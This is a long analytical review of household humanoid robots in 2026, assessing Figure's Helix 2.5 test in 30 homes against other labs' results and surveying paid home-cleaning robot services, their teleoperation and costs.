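The 财联社 report quoted two outside brokerages, but neither commented on the home test. Guoyuan Securities expected AI infrastructure and robot research to develop together, and long-term computing resources and data from real robots to give leading companies an advantage. Wanlian Securities said the humanoid industry was at the start of large-scale commercialisation and gradually moving from business customers to consumers, with a vast market ahead.

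These quotations suit investors. On 东方财富网, the word "robot" in the article links to a stock quote, and a notice at the bottom warns that the text is not investment advice. The report also covers Figure's agreement with Nscale, an AI infrastructure supplier, for about 100,000 Nvidia chips, which could reach $6 billion. Fox added that Nscale would start deploying the chips in the second half of 2027. The size of that commitment may matter more to an investor than whether the robot can fold four towels. A robotics company can also make money from factories while its home robot is still unreliable, so a brokerage's optimism about the industry is weak evidence of when households will be able to buy a robot.

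Tencent Technology, SecurityLab, Bernard and Fox quoted nobody from outside Figure on the result. 极客公园 quoted the robotics entrepreneur Nikolai Ensslen and ran a headline saying that Figure's peers think the robot cannot generalise at all. The headline is too harsh, because the robot finished 237 trials in homes it had never entered. It was therefore generalising to some extent, even if the homes resembled each other and the chores were familiar.

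Salvador compared Figure's claims with documents from other organisations, but did not quote a roboticist either. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, and Salvador warned readers not to mistake these for humanoids. The article also cites a review of 41 studies of robots used to care for older people. The reviewers found benefits for depression and quality of life, and concerns about usability and safety. Salvador cautioned that the studies covered many kinds of care robot and did not show that the humanoids now on the market could safely provide personal care.

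This approach gives readers a better sense of proportion than an enthusiastic quotation would. But it leaves the 56% unchecked, because documents about factories and care homes can't show whether Figure scored its trials fairly.

### Mistakes in the coverage

Gubailovsky's article has the most serious errors, mostly in the text around it. The introduction calls Helix 2.5 a robot, although the article itself correctly calls it a model. That mistake could lead readers to assume that every improvement requires buying a new machine, when Figure can install new software on the Figure 03 robots it has already built. The description that TechInsider supplies to search engines goes further, presenting Helix 2.5 as a new humanoid that can handle cleaning "in any home", which Figure never claimed.

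The introduction also describes the robot dusting, which was not one of the three chores. It presents the robot's actions as limited by a "fixed programme", although only the list of chores was fixed, not the movements. The article then describes Index as containing thousands of hours of video, when people were uploading about 50,000 hours a day.

The article links to a third-party blog instead of Figure's post for its account of the model. Some of the errors may have come from the blog, but whoever wrote the introduction seems to have made others.

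Fox distinguished the model from the robot throughout. But like Koetsier, Fox treated lower prediction error as better performance, writing that the model's performance improved consistently as Index grew. SecurityLab and Tencent Technology correctly reported that the error in predicting the next action fell.

The remaining errors are smaller. SecurityLab's introduction refers to dozens of "random" bedrooms, but Figure chose which homes to rent, and nothing indicates that it chose them at random. Bernard's article first places the homes in San Francisco, then later in the wider Bay Area. IT之家 translated "humanoid" as a Chinese phrase meaning "human-like creature" in Figure's question about whether a humanoid could start work in an unfamiliar home.

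### What the public saw

In an archived copy of Adcock's thread on X, the first post, which calls generalization the "holy grail" of robotics, has 1.4 million views. The second, with about four hours of footage from the homes, has 219,100, and the third, which links to Figure's detailed account of the test, has 38,900. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. None of the three posts gives a success rate in its text, so readers would have had to follow the link to learn that the robot failed 44% of the time.

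The phrase "holy grail" spread more widely than the link to Figure's write-up. Gooya News embedded the first post in its article, and Fox used the phrase in its opening summary and later attributed it to Figure. The phrase makes the experiment sound like the end of a search, but Figure's write-up is more modest.

Some commentary turned from the test to what it might mean for the future. Three days after the launch, the technology site TechRadar published *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), an opinion piece whose headline quotes Adcock's remark that "We're building a new species here". The summary beneath it describes physical AI as coming in humanoid form and includes the question "are we ready?", which presupposes that the robots will arrive.

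Fox gave more than twice as many words to a Figure publicity stunt as to the success rates from the 30 homes. It reports that the company disposed of most of its Figure 02 robots by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel at a foundry in Finland, imitating a scene from *Terminator 2*. Arnold Schwarzenegger had suggested the stunt, and Figure trained a new AI model for the jump with stunt performers' movements as a reference.

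## Other research tests of robots in homes they had not seen

Physical Intelligence tested wheeled robots in homes not used in their training in April 2025, nearly 17 months before Figure released Helix 2.5. The robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms. Since then, developers have published results for new kitchens, new appliances and piles of towels, with scores ranging from about 20% to 99.5%. Most tested their own models under their own rules, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better robot.

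### π0.5 in three homes

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, like Helix, but the robots it controlled looked quite different from Figure 03. Each had two arms on a torso that moved up and down, a wheeled base that could roll in any direction, and a pincer instead of a hand on each arm. Such a robot only just counts as a household humanoid. π0.5 set targets for the arms, pincers, torso and base 50 times a second, with no other software planning paths or checking for collisions.

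Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing housework, from about 100 homes. These recordings made up no more than 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. Most of the rest came from other robots and the web. The company put fixed arms in a wider range of homes because they are lighter and easier to move than wheeled robots. It added laboratory recordings of many kinds of robot, and web images with captions and questions. Staff also labelled the steps within each chore.

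In the second stage, the company dropped the laboratory recordings to concentrate on homes and added spoken coaching, in which expert users told a robot which step to do next. The model learned to choose steps as they had. Given the command "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first writes a step such as "pick up the pillow" and then generates one second of movement towards it. One network does both jobs, whereas Helix divides them between networks running at different speeds.

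Physical Intelligence retrained the model with one data source left out at a time to find out which sources mattered. In one test, the robot had to put named objects of unfamiliar kinds in a drawer. Physical Intelligence reports a score of 94% with all the data, 74% without the web data, 49% without the laboratory recordings and 31% without the data from fixed arms in other homes. The wheeled robot thus learned a great deal from arms that were fixed in place. This partly supports the idea behind Index that a robot can learn from bodies unlike its own, but the other bodies here were robots with recorded joint movements, while Index records people.

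The company ran its most realistic test in three real homes. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task in each home. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The score was roughly the percentage of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%.

Physical Intelligence made its detailed comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms, where it could control the conditions. The 94% comes from those rooms, as does an average of 83% on tasks closer to the training data. The company found that scores in the mock rooms were representative of scores in the real homes. But three homes are too few to show that this holds for homes in general, and Figure's 30 homes are a clear improvement in this respect.

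π0.5 has better evidence than Helix 2.5 on how much an unfamiliar room matters. Physical Intelligence trained models on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each the same number of examples, and scored them on four chores in the mock rooms, including making a bed. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. A control model, trained on data from the test rooms themselves, did about as well as the model trained on 104 other places. By then, unfamiliar surroundings were costing the robot very little, at least in rooms like these.

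Another model was trained on data from the test rooms but not on data from other robots or the web. It did much worse than the control, so broad training helped even when training included the test rooms. These experiments also measured how well robots did chores, whereas Figure's scaling experiment measured only how well the model predicted recorded movements.

### New kitchens, new arms and new tasks

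In March 2026, Physical Intelligence gave a later model, π0.6, a memory that stores recent events as camera observations and older ones as written notes. The model can now keep track of a job, such as cleaning a whole kitchen, for up to 15 minutes. Without this memory, a robot may search the same cupboard again or repeat a grasp that has just failed.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues tested the next model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had not seen in training. The robot had to tidy things away, use the furniture and wipe up spills in 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions. π0.7 followed a much higher percentage of all the instructions correctly than π0.5 and π0.6 did. However, the instructions divided each job into steps. In the three-home test, π0.5 received only a command such as "place the dishes in the sink" and had to choose the steps itself.

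A single π0.7 model also matched separately trained specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. An owner would want one robot that can switch between chores. π0.7 is better evidence than Figure's three separate controllers that one model can do this, although the comparison with specialist models was not a test in unfamiliar homes.

π0.7 learned partly from failed attempts and other poor recordings, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Ai and colleagues checked whether the labels mattered by training models on progressively larger and lower-quality sets of laundry recordings. With the labels, the models kept improving. Without them, more data could make the models worse. This suggests that the benefit of Figure's planned expansion of Index will depend on how well training distinguishes good examples from bad ones.

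The paper gives success rates of 60–80% for unseen tasks and for tasks on a robot that had never done them, and often more than 90% for tasks in the training data. The 60–80% is not directly comparable with Figure's 56%, because only the home and objects were new in Figure's test, while in these π0.7 tests the task itself was new or the robot had never done it.

One new task was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. π0.7 could not do this from a simple request, so a person talked it through the steps, starting with opening the air fryer. The researchers then trained a second model on those spoken steps to give the instructions in the person's place, and the robot did about as well. If this works widely, an owner could teach a robot a chore by talking, without anyone collecting new recordings of robot movements.

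Physical Intelligence and The Decoder disagree about how new the task was. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points to a video in DROID, a collection of robot recordings, in which an arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence considers such recordings "quite different" from the test, but The Decoder finds them structurally very close. Ai and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that they cannot say for certain which tasks are unseen, because their data contain so many scenes. Figure has the same difficulty with Index.

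*RDT2* describes a model intended to control different robot arms in new settings without retraining for each one. Its developers collected more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a portable hand-held device, about 20 times as much as the robot recordings used to train the first Helix. People can carry the device into many homes without bringing a robot.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Developers upload their own recordings, train a model on them, test it on a robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. Companies have used the models on machines as different as kitchen robots and a wheel loader. This method is practical for a business with one job to automate, but each job still requires new data, which a household is unlikely to collect.

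### Folding towels

Several developers' robots have handled towels, so towels offer the closest comparison with one of Figure's chores. An earlier version of Helix learned to pick towels from a mixed pile and return the extras if it grabbed more than one. Figure describes the robot tracing a towel's edge with its thumb and pinching the corners before folding.

π0.7 has only pincers to work with. Ai and colleagues had it fold towels and T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which they had collected no laundry data. On the smaller arms used for training, human operators often tilted the pincer to press the cloth against the table. On the large arms, the model grasped the cloth from directly above, which suited them better. It had adapted the skill to a different body, though at a workstation and not in a home.

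The highest success rate comes from an industrial laundry in France. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported in December that a robot built by the start-up Gobano Robotics had folded white towels there for an 18-hour shift, with a 99.5% success rate and at 68% of a human worker's pace. Gobano ran the test and reported the numbers itself.

If the 99.5% applies to each towel, Gobano's robot would fold four in a row about 98% of the time. Figure's robots did so in 62% of trials. By the earlier rough estimate of 89% success per towel, Figure's robots failed on about 11% of towels, more than twenty times the 0.5% for Gobano's.

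Gobano's robot had a much narrower job. It folded one kind of towel in one building and never had to work in an unfamiliar bedroom. The result shows that a robot can fold towels reliably under favourable conditions, so the difficulty of handling cloth is unlikely to be the only cause of Figure's failures. A household that only wanted towels folded might be better served by a dedicated folding machine.

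### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Gobano's 99.5% is much higher than Figure's 56% partly because the tests had different requirements. The table also includes a result for π0.5 from MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark that uses simulated indoor scenes.

| Model or robot, and tester | Robot | Where | Chores | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5, Figure | Humanoid on legs | 30 rented homes | Tidying toys, folding towels, making beds | Whole chores finished in time | 56% |
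| π0.5, Physical Intelligence | Two arms on wheels | 3 real homes | Dishes, drawer items, laundry | Steps completed | Similar to mock rooms |
| π0.5, Physical Intelligence | Two arms on wheels | Mock rooms | Tasks close to training; unfamiliar objects into a drawer | Steps completed | 83%; 94% |
| π0.7, Physical Intelligence | Arms with pincers | 4 kitchens, 2 bedrooms | Tidying, using furniture, wiping spills | Instructions followed | Well above π0.5 and π0.6 |
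| π0.7, Physical Intelligence | Two large fixed arms | Workstation | Folding T-shirts | Whole shirts; steps completed | 80%; 85.6% |
| Gobano's robot, Gobano | Purpose-built folding robot | 1 industrial laundry | Folding white towels | Successful folds | 99.5% |
| π0.5, Multiverse Computing | Simulated | MolmoSpaces | Benchmark tasks | Benchmark score | 20.5% |

Partial credit makes the biggest difference. Suppose a chore has *n* equal steps and a robot completes an average share *q* of them. Its success rate on whole chores can range from 1 − *n*(1 − *q*), if it misses just one step in each failed trial, to *q*, if it completes no steps in the trials it fails. For a five-step chore and a score of 83%, that range is 15% to 83%.

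Partial credit could have raised Figure's scores. Its robots fully tidied the living room in 40% of trials. With partial credit, they would have scored 96% if they had put away 13 of the 14 toys in every failed trial, and still 40% if they had put away none. Across all three chores, the overall score could have been anywhere from 56% to about 93%.

The choice of measure mattered in the T-shirt test, which Ai and colleagues scored by both steps completed and shirts finished. They compared π0.7 with ten experienced human operators who were using the large arms for this task for the first time. The operators led π0.7 by about five points on steps completed, 90.9% to 85.6%, but the two were nearly equal on shirts finished, at 80.6% and 80%.

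Some companies instead measure how much of the time a robot works without help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot from Weave Robotics, running a Physical Intelligence model, was autonomous 92% of the time. Over a ten-hour day, that leaves 48 minutes when it was not autonomous. The 92% doesn't show how many garments the robot folded properly or how many whole jobs it finished without help.

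The robots' bodies differ too. A wheeled robot stays upright while it reaches into a drawer, but Figure 03 has to keep its balance. Legs can also take a robot through gaps where a wheeled base would not fit. A legged robot that scores lower than a wheeled one may still have solved a harder control problem. That matters to a researcher, but an owner who only wants the dishes in the sink has no reason to judge the legged robot more leniently.

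A robot's score can depend on the time limit as well as its skill. A shorter limit for towels might have turned some of Figure's successes into failures. Gobano reported speed separately, which makes it easier to see that its robot was reliable but slower than a person.

A public benchmark avoids some of these problems by giving every model the same tasks. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Robotics & physical AI* carried scores on one such benchmark, MolmoSpaces, from Multiverse Computing, a company that makes AI models smaller. The original π0.5 scored 20.5%, and Multiverse's version, which is 60% smaller, scored 30.8%. These low scores don't contradict the 83% and 94% from the mock rooms, because the tasks and conditions were different, but they show how far a model's score can fall when someone other than its developer chooses the test. However, Multiverse reported the comparison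 itself, and the result favoured its own product.

### Whether Figure was first

Physical Intelligence described π0.5 as the first robot system trained end to end, from camera images to movements, to do long and dexterous jobs in entirely new homes. The company acknowledged in its paper that earlier robots had picked up objects and done other simple tasks in unfamiliar homes, usually for less than a minute. Its 2025 claim to be first therefore depends on the jobs being long and dexterous. By September 2026, no company could claim to be the first to have a robot do housework in an unfamiliar home.

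Figure makes the narrower claim that it has the first evidence of whole-body skills learned from people and used in new places. Figure uses "whole body" to mean every joint from the legs to the fingers. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had already controlled all the moving parts of its robots, including the base and torso, with one network, so Figure's claim to be first holds only if "whole body" includes balancing on legs and using fingers.

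The definition of "humanoid" matters just as much. π0.5's robots have two arms and a torso, but they have no hands and move on wheels. They are borderline cases under a loose definition that allows wheels, and a strict one that requires legs would exclude them.

Physical Intelligence had also worked on learning from people before Helix 2.5. In December 2025, it published a study of how the ability to learn robot tasks from human video emerges as models grow, and π0.7 later used first-person human video as one of its sources. Figure, by contrast, pretrained Helix 2.5 on human recordings alone. Figure's claim to the first scaling law for transfer from humans to a humanoid is similarly narrow. Others had already studied how scale affects transfer from humans to robots, but Figure measured a predictable curve for a humanoid.

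Figure's claims seem to hold if read strictly. None of the other experiments used a robot with legs and fingers, pretrained only on human recordings, to do whole chores in unfamiliar homes, though another company could have done the same in private. Being first in this sense is a matter of research methods, and is little evidence of whether Figure's robot does housework better than one on wheels.

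### What a shared test would need

To compare these robots fairly, an outside organisation would have to test them on the same chores in the same homes. It could include both legged and wheeled robots, as long as some rooms were narrow and it did not clear the floor for any of them. Every robot would get the same command, such as "tidy the living room", because a list of steps would do some of the robot's planning for it.

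For each trial, testers should publish whether the robot finished the chore, what share of the steps it completed, how long it took, and every intervention with the reason for it. Readers could then apply Figure's scoring rule or Physical Intelligence's to any robot.

It is harder to guarantee that the homes, objects and chores are new to the robots. Developers could submit a fixed version of their model before the organiser chose the homes and bought the toys and towels, so that nobody could deliberately train on them. The pretraining data could still include similar objects, so developers would also need to disclose how much each robot had practised each chore, and testers could include a few chores announced only on the day.

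The test would need about 385 independent trials of each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that finishes 50% of chores and one that finishes 60%. Spreading the same number of trials over more homes would make the test more informative. If results within a home are as alike as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.28), 420 trials are equivalent to about 90 independent ones when spread over 30 homes, and about 228 when spread over 105.

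Simulation is much cheaper, and a benchmark such as MolmoSpaces can test every model in identical scenes. But cloth is difficult to simulate accurately, as is the contact between a fingertip and a thin fold of fabric. Simulated tests could help developers compare models quickly and choose which ones to try in real homes.

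## Robots sold, rented or on trial in homes in 2026

By December 2026, households in San Francisco could join a waiting list for humanoid cleaning robots at about $30 an hour each. People at a control centre steered these robots for at least part of each visit. Customers in the United States could also order a humanoid for $20,000, but there was no clear public record of any customer receiving one. Figure had not started selling to households.

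Homes are still a tiny part of the humanoid business. Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to *The Intelligence Platform for Humanoid Robotics* from the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. For 2025, the bank Barclays estimated that companies had deployed 15,000 humanoids, 90% of them in industrial settings, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. That leaves about 1,500 for all other uses, including homes.

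Companies often announce a home robot long before anyone receives it, so the table gives a date for each status.

| Robot | Kind | Latest status | Date of status | Price | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau Robotics' cleaners | Humanoid on legs | Paid visits to selected households | 3 December 2026 | $30 per robot-hour at launch; by November, $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit | One remote operator per robot, helped by AI |
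| Gatsby's cleaner | Full-size humanoid | First paid visit | May 2026 | $150 per clean | Unclear |
| 1X's NEO | Humanoid on legs | On order; first private deliveries planned by the end of 2026 | May 2026 | $20,000, or $499 a month | AI for some actions, a remote operator for harder chores |
| GigaAI's SeeLight S1 | Humanoid on wheels | Working in a model apartment; 100-household trial planned | June 2026 | Free during the trial | AI, according to GigaAI |
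| Tesla's Optimus | Humanoid on legs | Shipping expected in 2027 | 4 December 2026 | Not on sale | No home use confirmed |
| Figure 03 | Humanoid on legs | Tested in rented homes | November 2026 | Not on sale to households | AI in Figure's test |

### Tau's cleaners in San Francisco

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, announced its cleaning service at the end of July 2026. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026), a Euronews article from September, converts the service's $30 price to about €26. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Frandino's October story for Reuters, is probably about Tau too. It describes a San Francisco company offering humanoid cleaning in cluttered, unpredictable homes, which fits Tau, but the headline and summary don't name the company, and a rival called Gatsby cleans homes in the same city.

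Tau's robots stand about four and a half feet (137 cm) tall and cost $50,000 each to make. Mugglehead's *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in San Francisco* reports that they combine hardware from Unitree, a Chinese robot manufacturer, with Tau's own cameras, claws and computers. Staff bring them to the customer's home by minivan.

The robots vacuum, wipe surfaces, scrub toilets, clear clutter and take out rubbish, and they can move chairs and laundry baskets to clean around them. They don't climb ladders, work outdoors, or handle biohazards, medication or cash, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Tau also requires an adult to stay at home for the whole visit, though they can do other things while the robot works.

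The service had cleaned more than 50 apartments and condominiums by early September and had completed a couple of hundred cleanings by early November, an average of about 14 a week in the 14 weeks after launch. Alex Koch, Tau's co-founder and chief executive, told CBS News that the company plans to reach 1,000 a week in San Francisco by 2027, roughly 70 times that rate.

KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reported in the summer that Tau expected to start expanding the following year, first around the Bay Area and then to other large American cities. On 3 December, Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, found that Tau's website already listed Los Angeles as well as the Bay Area, though the company was still selecting households from a waitlist.

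### How much the operator does

Koch has said that today's AI cannot fully control a humanoid. In ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), he explained that a person at a central location operates each robot, while AI helps with balance and motor control. The operator decides when to let the robot do a task by itself and when to take over.

Tau's founders have given different accounts of how autonomously their robot vacuums. In July, Koch said that vacuuming already worked "pretty well". In August, he told CBS News that the robot didn't know where to vacuum and that people mostly directed it. In November, co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said it could vacuum and mop without human help. The robot may have improved between August and November. The founders may also have been describing different kinds of autonomy, since pushing a vacuum across a floor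 is a separate skill from deciding which parts need it.

Other chores depend much more on the operator. To make beds and fold laundry, the operator performs the motions, and the robot copies them using sensor data. Figure 03 attempted very similar chores without an operator guiding its arms. Tau's robot, which households can hire, is therefore less autonomous on these chores than Figure 03, which they cannot buy. Tau could start selling earlier because it pays people to do the work its AI can't do.

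Tau's robots don't yet save labour. Two robots working for an hour need two hours of operator time, plus the time staff spend driving them there. Tau acknowledges that its robots are slower and less capable than a human cleaner, so a person would probably clean the same flat in fewer hours of work.

The labor cost per robot would fall if one operator could look after several robots. If each robot needs an operator for a fraction *f* of the time, one person can handle at most 1/*f* robots. For example, if robots need help for a quarter of each visit, one operator could handle at most four, and fewer in practice because two robots will sometimes need help at once. Koch hopes to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029.

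### Two visits to one apartment

The most informative account of the service comes from a journalist who booked it without at first telling Tau that they were a reporter, so the company had no reason to send its best robot or operator. MIT Technology Review published the story on 6 November, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it.

On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. Tau didn't charge for the visit and offered another.

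The second went more smoothly, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots physically capable of cleaning, and thorough but slow.

Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had told ABC News in July that he would be very surprised if the robots could do "anything close to a useful job". The second visit suggests that they can do some useful cleaning with an operator's help, but it doesn't resolve Goldberg's doubts about what robots can do alone. Two visits to one apartment are too few to estimate how often bookings go wrong.

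The robot made mistakes on the second visit even though a human operator was available throughout. A person knows that a dripping tap needs another turn, so if the tap still drips, the operator may not have noticed it through the robot's cameras, or the claws may not have been able to turn it properly. Better AI won't fix either problem by itself, so some of the remaining work is on hands, sensors and controls.

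### Gatsby and a cleaner in Shenzhen

Gatsby began paid cleaning before Tau. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that Gatsby sent a full-size humanoid to its first paying customer in May 2026, and describes this as a first for the United States. Gatsby picked the customer at random from its waitlist, and the robot "worked alone" in the apartment for about three hours. "Worked alone" could mean that AI controlled the robot, or only that no staff were in the room.

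Gatsby charges a flat $150 regardless of apartment size. Its founder, Frishberg, who has an obvious interest in the comparison, writes that ordinary cleaning services in San Francisco average $150 to $300, so the robot costs about as much as the cheaper ones. The quality of the work is harder to judge than the price, because one random customer's experience is weak evidence of what other customers will get.

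X Square, a robotics company in Shenzhen, China, sends its robot to homes with a human cleaner. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* describes a three-hour visit in which the robot wiped surfaces, cleaned a cat litter box and changed the bin liners. The cleaner talked to the client and did the deep disinfection. The robot and the cleaner folded the duvet together, each holding a corner.

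X Square's arrangement is more modest than replacing the cleaner with a robot, but the customer still gets a clean home when the robot fails, because the human cleaner can finish whatever it leaves undone. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of what the robot can do.

### NEO, the robot people can order

1X, a robotics company founded in Norway and backed by OpenAI, sells NEO, the best-known household humanoid. NEO walks on two legs and wears a soft knitted suit and shoes. On its product page, 1X offers early access for $20,000, with priority delivery in 2026, or a subscription for $499 a month, with later delivery.

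1X had been testing its robots in homes for some time before it took orders. Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes* describes one robot's stay with the filmmaker Jason Carman in September 2024. Over two days, the robot, operated remotely by a person, made coffee, told a joke and passed Carman an egg. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, argues that a robot needs many different settings to learn even a simple skill. For example, he says that to pick up a coffee cup well, it should see as many cups among as many people as possible.

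When Wall Street Journal reporter Joanna Stern tried NEO in 2025, the robot did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). For chores as complicated as vacuuming or cleaning a bathroom, the owner would have to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset control it remotely. KnowTechie reports that Stern compared the day to one spent with a toddler and described the next few years as "raising" a robot rather than owning a useful one.

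The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* describes a more even split between AI and human control. NEO's AI walked it through a dining room and kitchen. Its hands, which do most of the housework, still needed a technician, who guided them with a headset and two joysticks and also spoke for the robot.

Those tests are more than a year old, and the software has changed since. In January, 1X (2026) announced a new model that learns from internet video and is then fine-tuned on robot data. The company says NEO can use the model to attempt requests involving objects and places it has never encountered. This is an ambitious claim like Figure's, but the announcement is weaker evidence than Figure's test because being able to attempt any request doesn't show how often NEO succeeds. In late October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним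 неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a headset.

The headline of that Russian article, which translates as "Humanoids have finally come into apartments, but with one awkward catch", is premature for paying customers. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported in May that production was under way and that 1X planned the first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year. The first robots went to the company's own laboratory and to internal home testing, according to a 1X press release carried by ohsem.me. With less than a month of 2026 left, 1X had little time to meet that deadline.

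1X has built a factory to supply far more homes than that. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the plant in Hayward, California, can make 10,000 robots in its first year, with a target of more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. But capacity is a poor guide to output, as Figure's factory has shown.

Awards are a poor guide to whether a robot is ready for home use. In October 2026, TIME put NEO on its list of the year's best inventions (*1X Neo*, 2026). It had given Figure 03 the same honour in October 2025, the same month it reported that the robot would not be ready for home use when released.

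### The SeeLight S1 and its 100 households

GigaAI, a company in Wuhan, unveiled the SeeLight S1, a robot with a humanoid upper body on wheels, on 20 May 2026. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes two of the robots at work in a model apartment of about 150 square metres. One fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes, then cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher. The other took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe.

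That article reports that a first batch of 100 had "entered household testing" by June, but it also quotes Zhu Zheng, GigaAI's co-founder, as saying that trials would open to real households in the third quarter. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (闫, 2026), published a day later, confirms that the company had announced a plan to lend 100 robots to ordinary households free of charge, starting that quarter. Both reports came out before the planned start, so they are evidence that the company planned the trial, not that it had delivered any robots.

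The model apartment was also much easier for the robots than an unfamiliar home, because they had trained there for just under a month to learn those chores. Figure's robots had no such practice in the 30 test homes. If GigaAI had to train the S1 for a month in every customer's flat, it could not sell the robot as an ordinary appliance.

In GigaAI's promotional video, the S1 also makes the bed, cooks tomatoes with eggs, cleans the toilet, hangs out the laundry and feeds the fish. Ye Yun, GigaAI's head of research and development, says the robot adapts when someone moves the furniture and keeps working when someone interrupts it. The planned trial would be a good test of those claims if GigaAI also publishes the robot's failures.

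Some people who have tried robot housekeeping in China were less impressed. Shen and Du mention reports of robots taking more than five minutes to tidy four books and more than ten to fold one garment, and spilling water when reaching for a mug. They don't say which company's robots these were, so they may not have been the S1. Figure allowed its robots three minutes per towel, so a robot as slow as these would have failed every towel trial.

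People still want the robots, and GigaAI's WeChat account received more than 2,000 messages from people hoping to take part. They included a couple aged 75 who struggled with cooking and cleaning, and a woman who looks after two children and her elderly parents. The company's survey found that the public would accept a price of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $7,400 to $14,800. Even the top of that range is about a quarter below NEO's price.

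Zhu says GigaAI will choose homes that reflect real life and cover different kinds of family, including some with children or elderly residents. That would be a harder test than Figure's, in which the robot never had to work around a family. GigaAI also planned to launch the S1's successor, the S2, in the third quarter, with a longer reach and a smaller base for cramped kitchens and bathrooms. If households receive the S2 instead, the trial will provide little evidence about the S1.

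### Other robots

Tesla's Optimus has no confirmed home use in 2026, and HumanoidMegaHub reported on 4 December that Optimus would ship in 2027. Unitree's hardware has reached homes through Tau. The trial result for Weave Robotics' laundry robot doesn't show how many households have the robot.

*Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) covers the year that the historian Emily Kate Genatowski spent living with a humanoid robot, which she described in a TED talk. The robot smashed crockery, weighed 60 kg in a transport case that resembled a box for a corpse, and no company would insure it. One person's experience can't establish how common such problems are, but a year can reveal problems that a ten-minute trial would not, such as having nowhere to store the robot or being unable to lift it.

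### What a week of robot help costs

Assuming it lasts five years, a $20,000 NEO costs about $77 a week, before repairs and any subscriptions. If it lasts three years, the cost rises to $128 a week. The $499 monthly plan costs $115 a week, and the total paid passes $20,000 with the 41st payment.

A weekly visit from two of Tau's robots costs $60, which is $17 less than the weekly cost of owning NEO. At Tau's launch price of $30 per robot-hour, $77 would pay for about 2.6 hours of work by one robot, so owning NEO is cheaper only if it does more than that much equally useful work each week. A robot kept in the house could do an hour of useful work a day, which would bring the cost down to $11 an hour, but time spent on failed attempts doesn't count.

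The cost of remote help could greatly change the comparison. Suppose an operator costs $20 an hour. The $20,000 price would then cover 1,000 hours of help, or just under four hours a week for five years, with nothing left to build the robot. A company that sells a robot outright can afford a lot of teleoperation only if it charges separately for it or the robot soon stops needing it.

Tau's price is not a reliable guide to the long-term cost of robot cleaning either. At $30 an hour, a robot that costs $50,000 to make has to work for about 1,667 hours to earn back that cost, not counting the operator, the van and the staff. If each of Tau's roughly 200 visits by early November had lasted an hour and used two robots, each billed at that rate, they would have brought in about $12,000, less than a quarter of the cost of one robot. Tau also records every visit to train its AI, and it may be charging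 much less than the service costs because those recordings are valuable to it.

Gatsby's $150 charge would work out to $50 an hour if every clean took as long as the first. At $77 a week, NEO costs about as much as one Gatsby clean every two weeks. A household that just wants a clean flat may still get better value from a human cleaner than from any of these, since Tau concedes that people are faster and more capable.

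### Evidence from paying customers

Paid visits expose problems that Figure's test could not. Figure's staff began each trial with the robot already inside the home. Tau's robot has to get out of a van and reach the front door, and the stairs stopped it almost at once. The equipment that overheated on that visit was miles from the apartment. A remote service can fail because of a headset, a network or an operator, even when the robot works.

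Customers also decide which failures matter. Tammie Siew, who let a Tau robot clean her apartment, told Euronews that its stumbling made it "almost endearing" and that she would wait a little longer if it meant not cleaning the toilet herself. Under Figure's rules, a robot that ran out of time would have failed. Koch says many of Tau's first customers rarely or never hired human cleaners, so they may be comparing the robot with doing the work themselves rather than with a professional.

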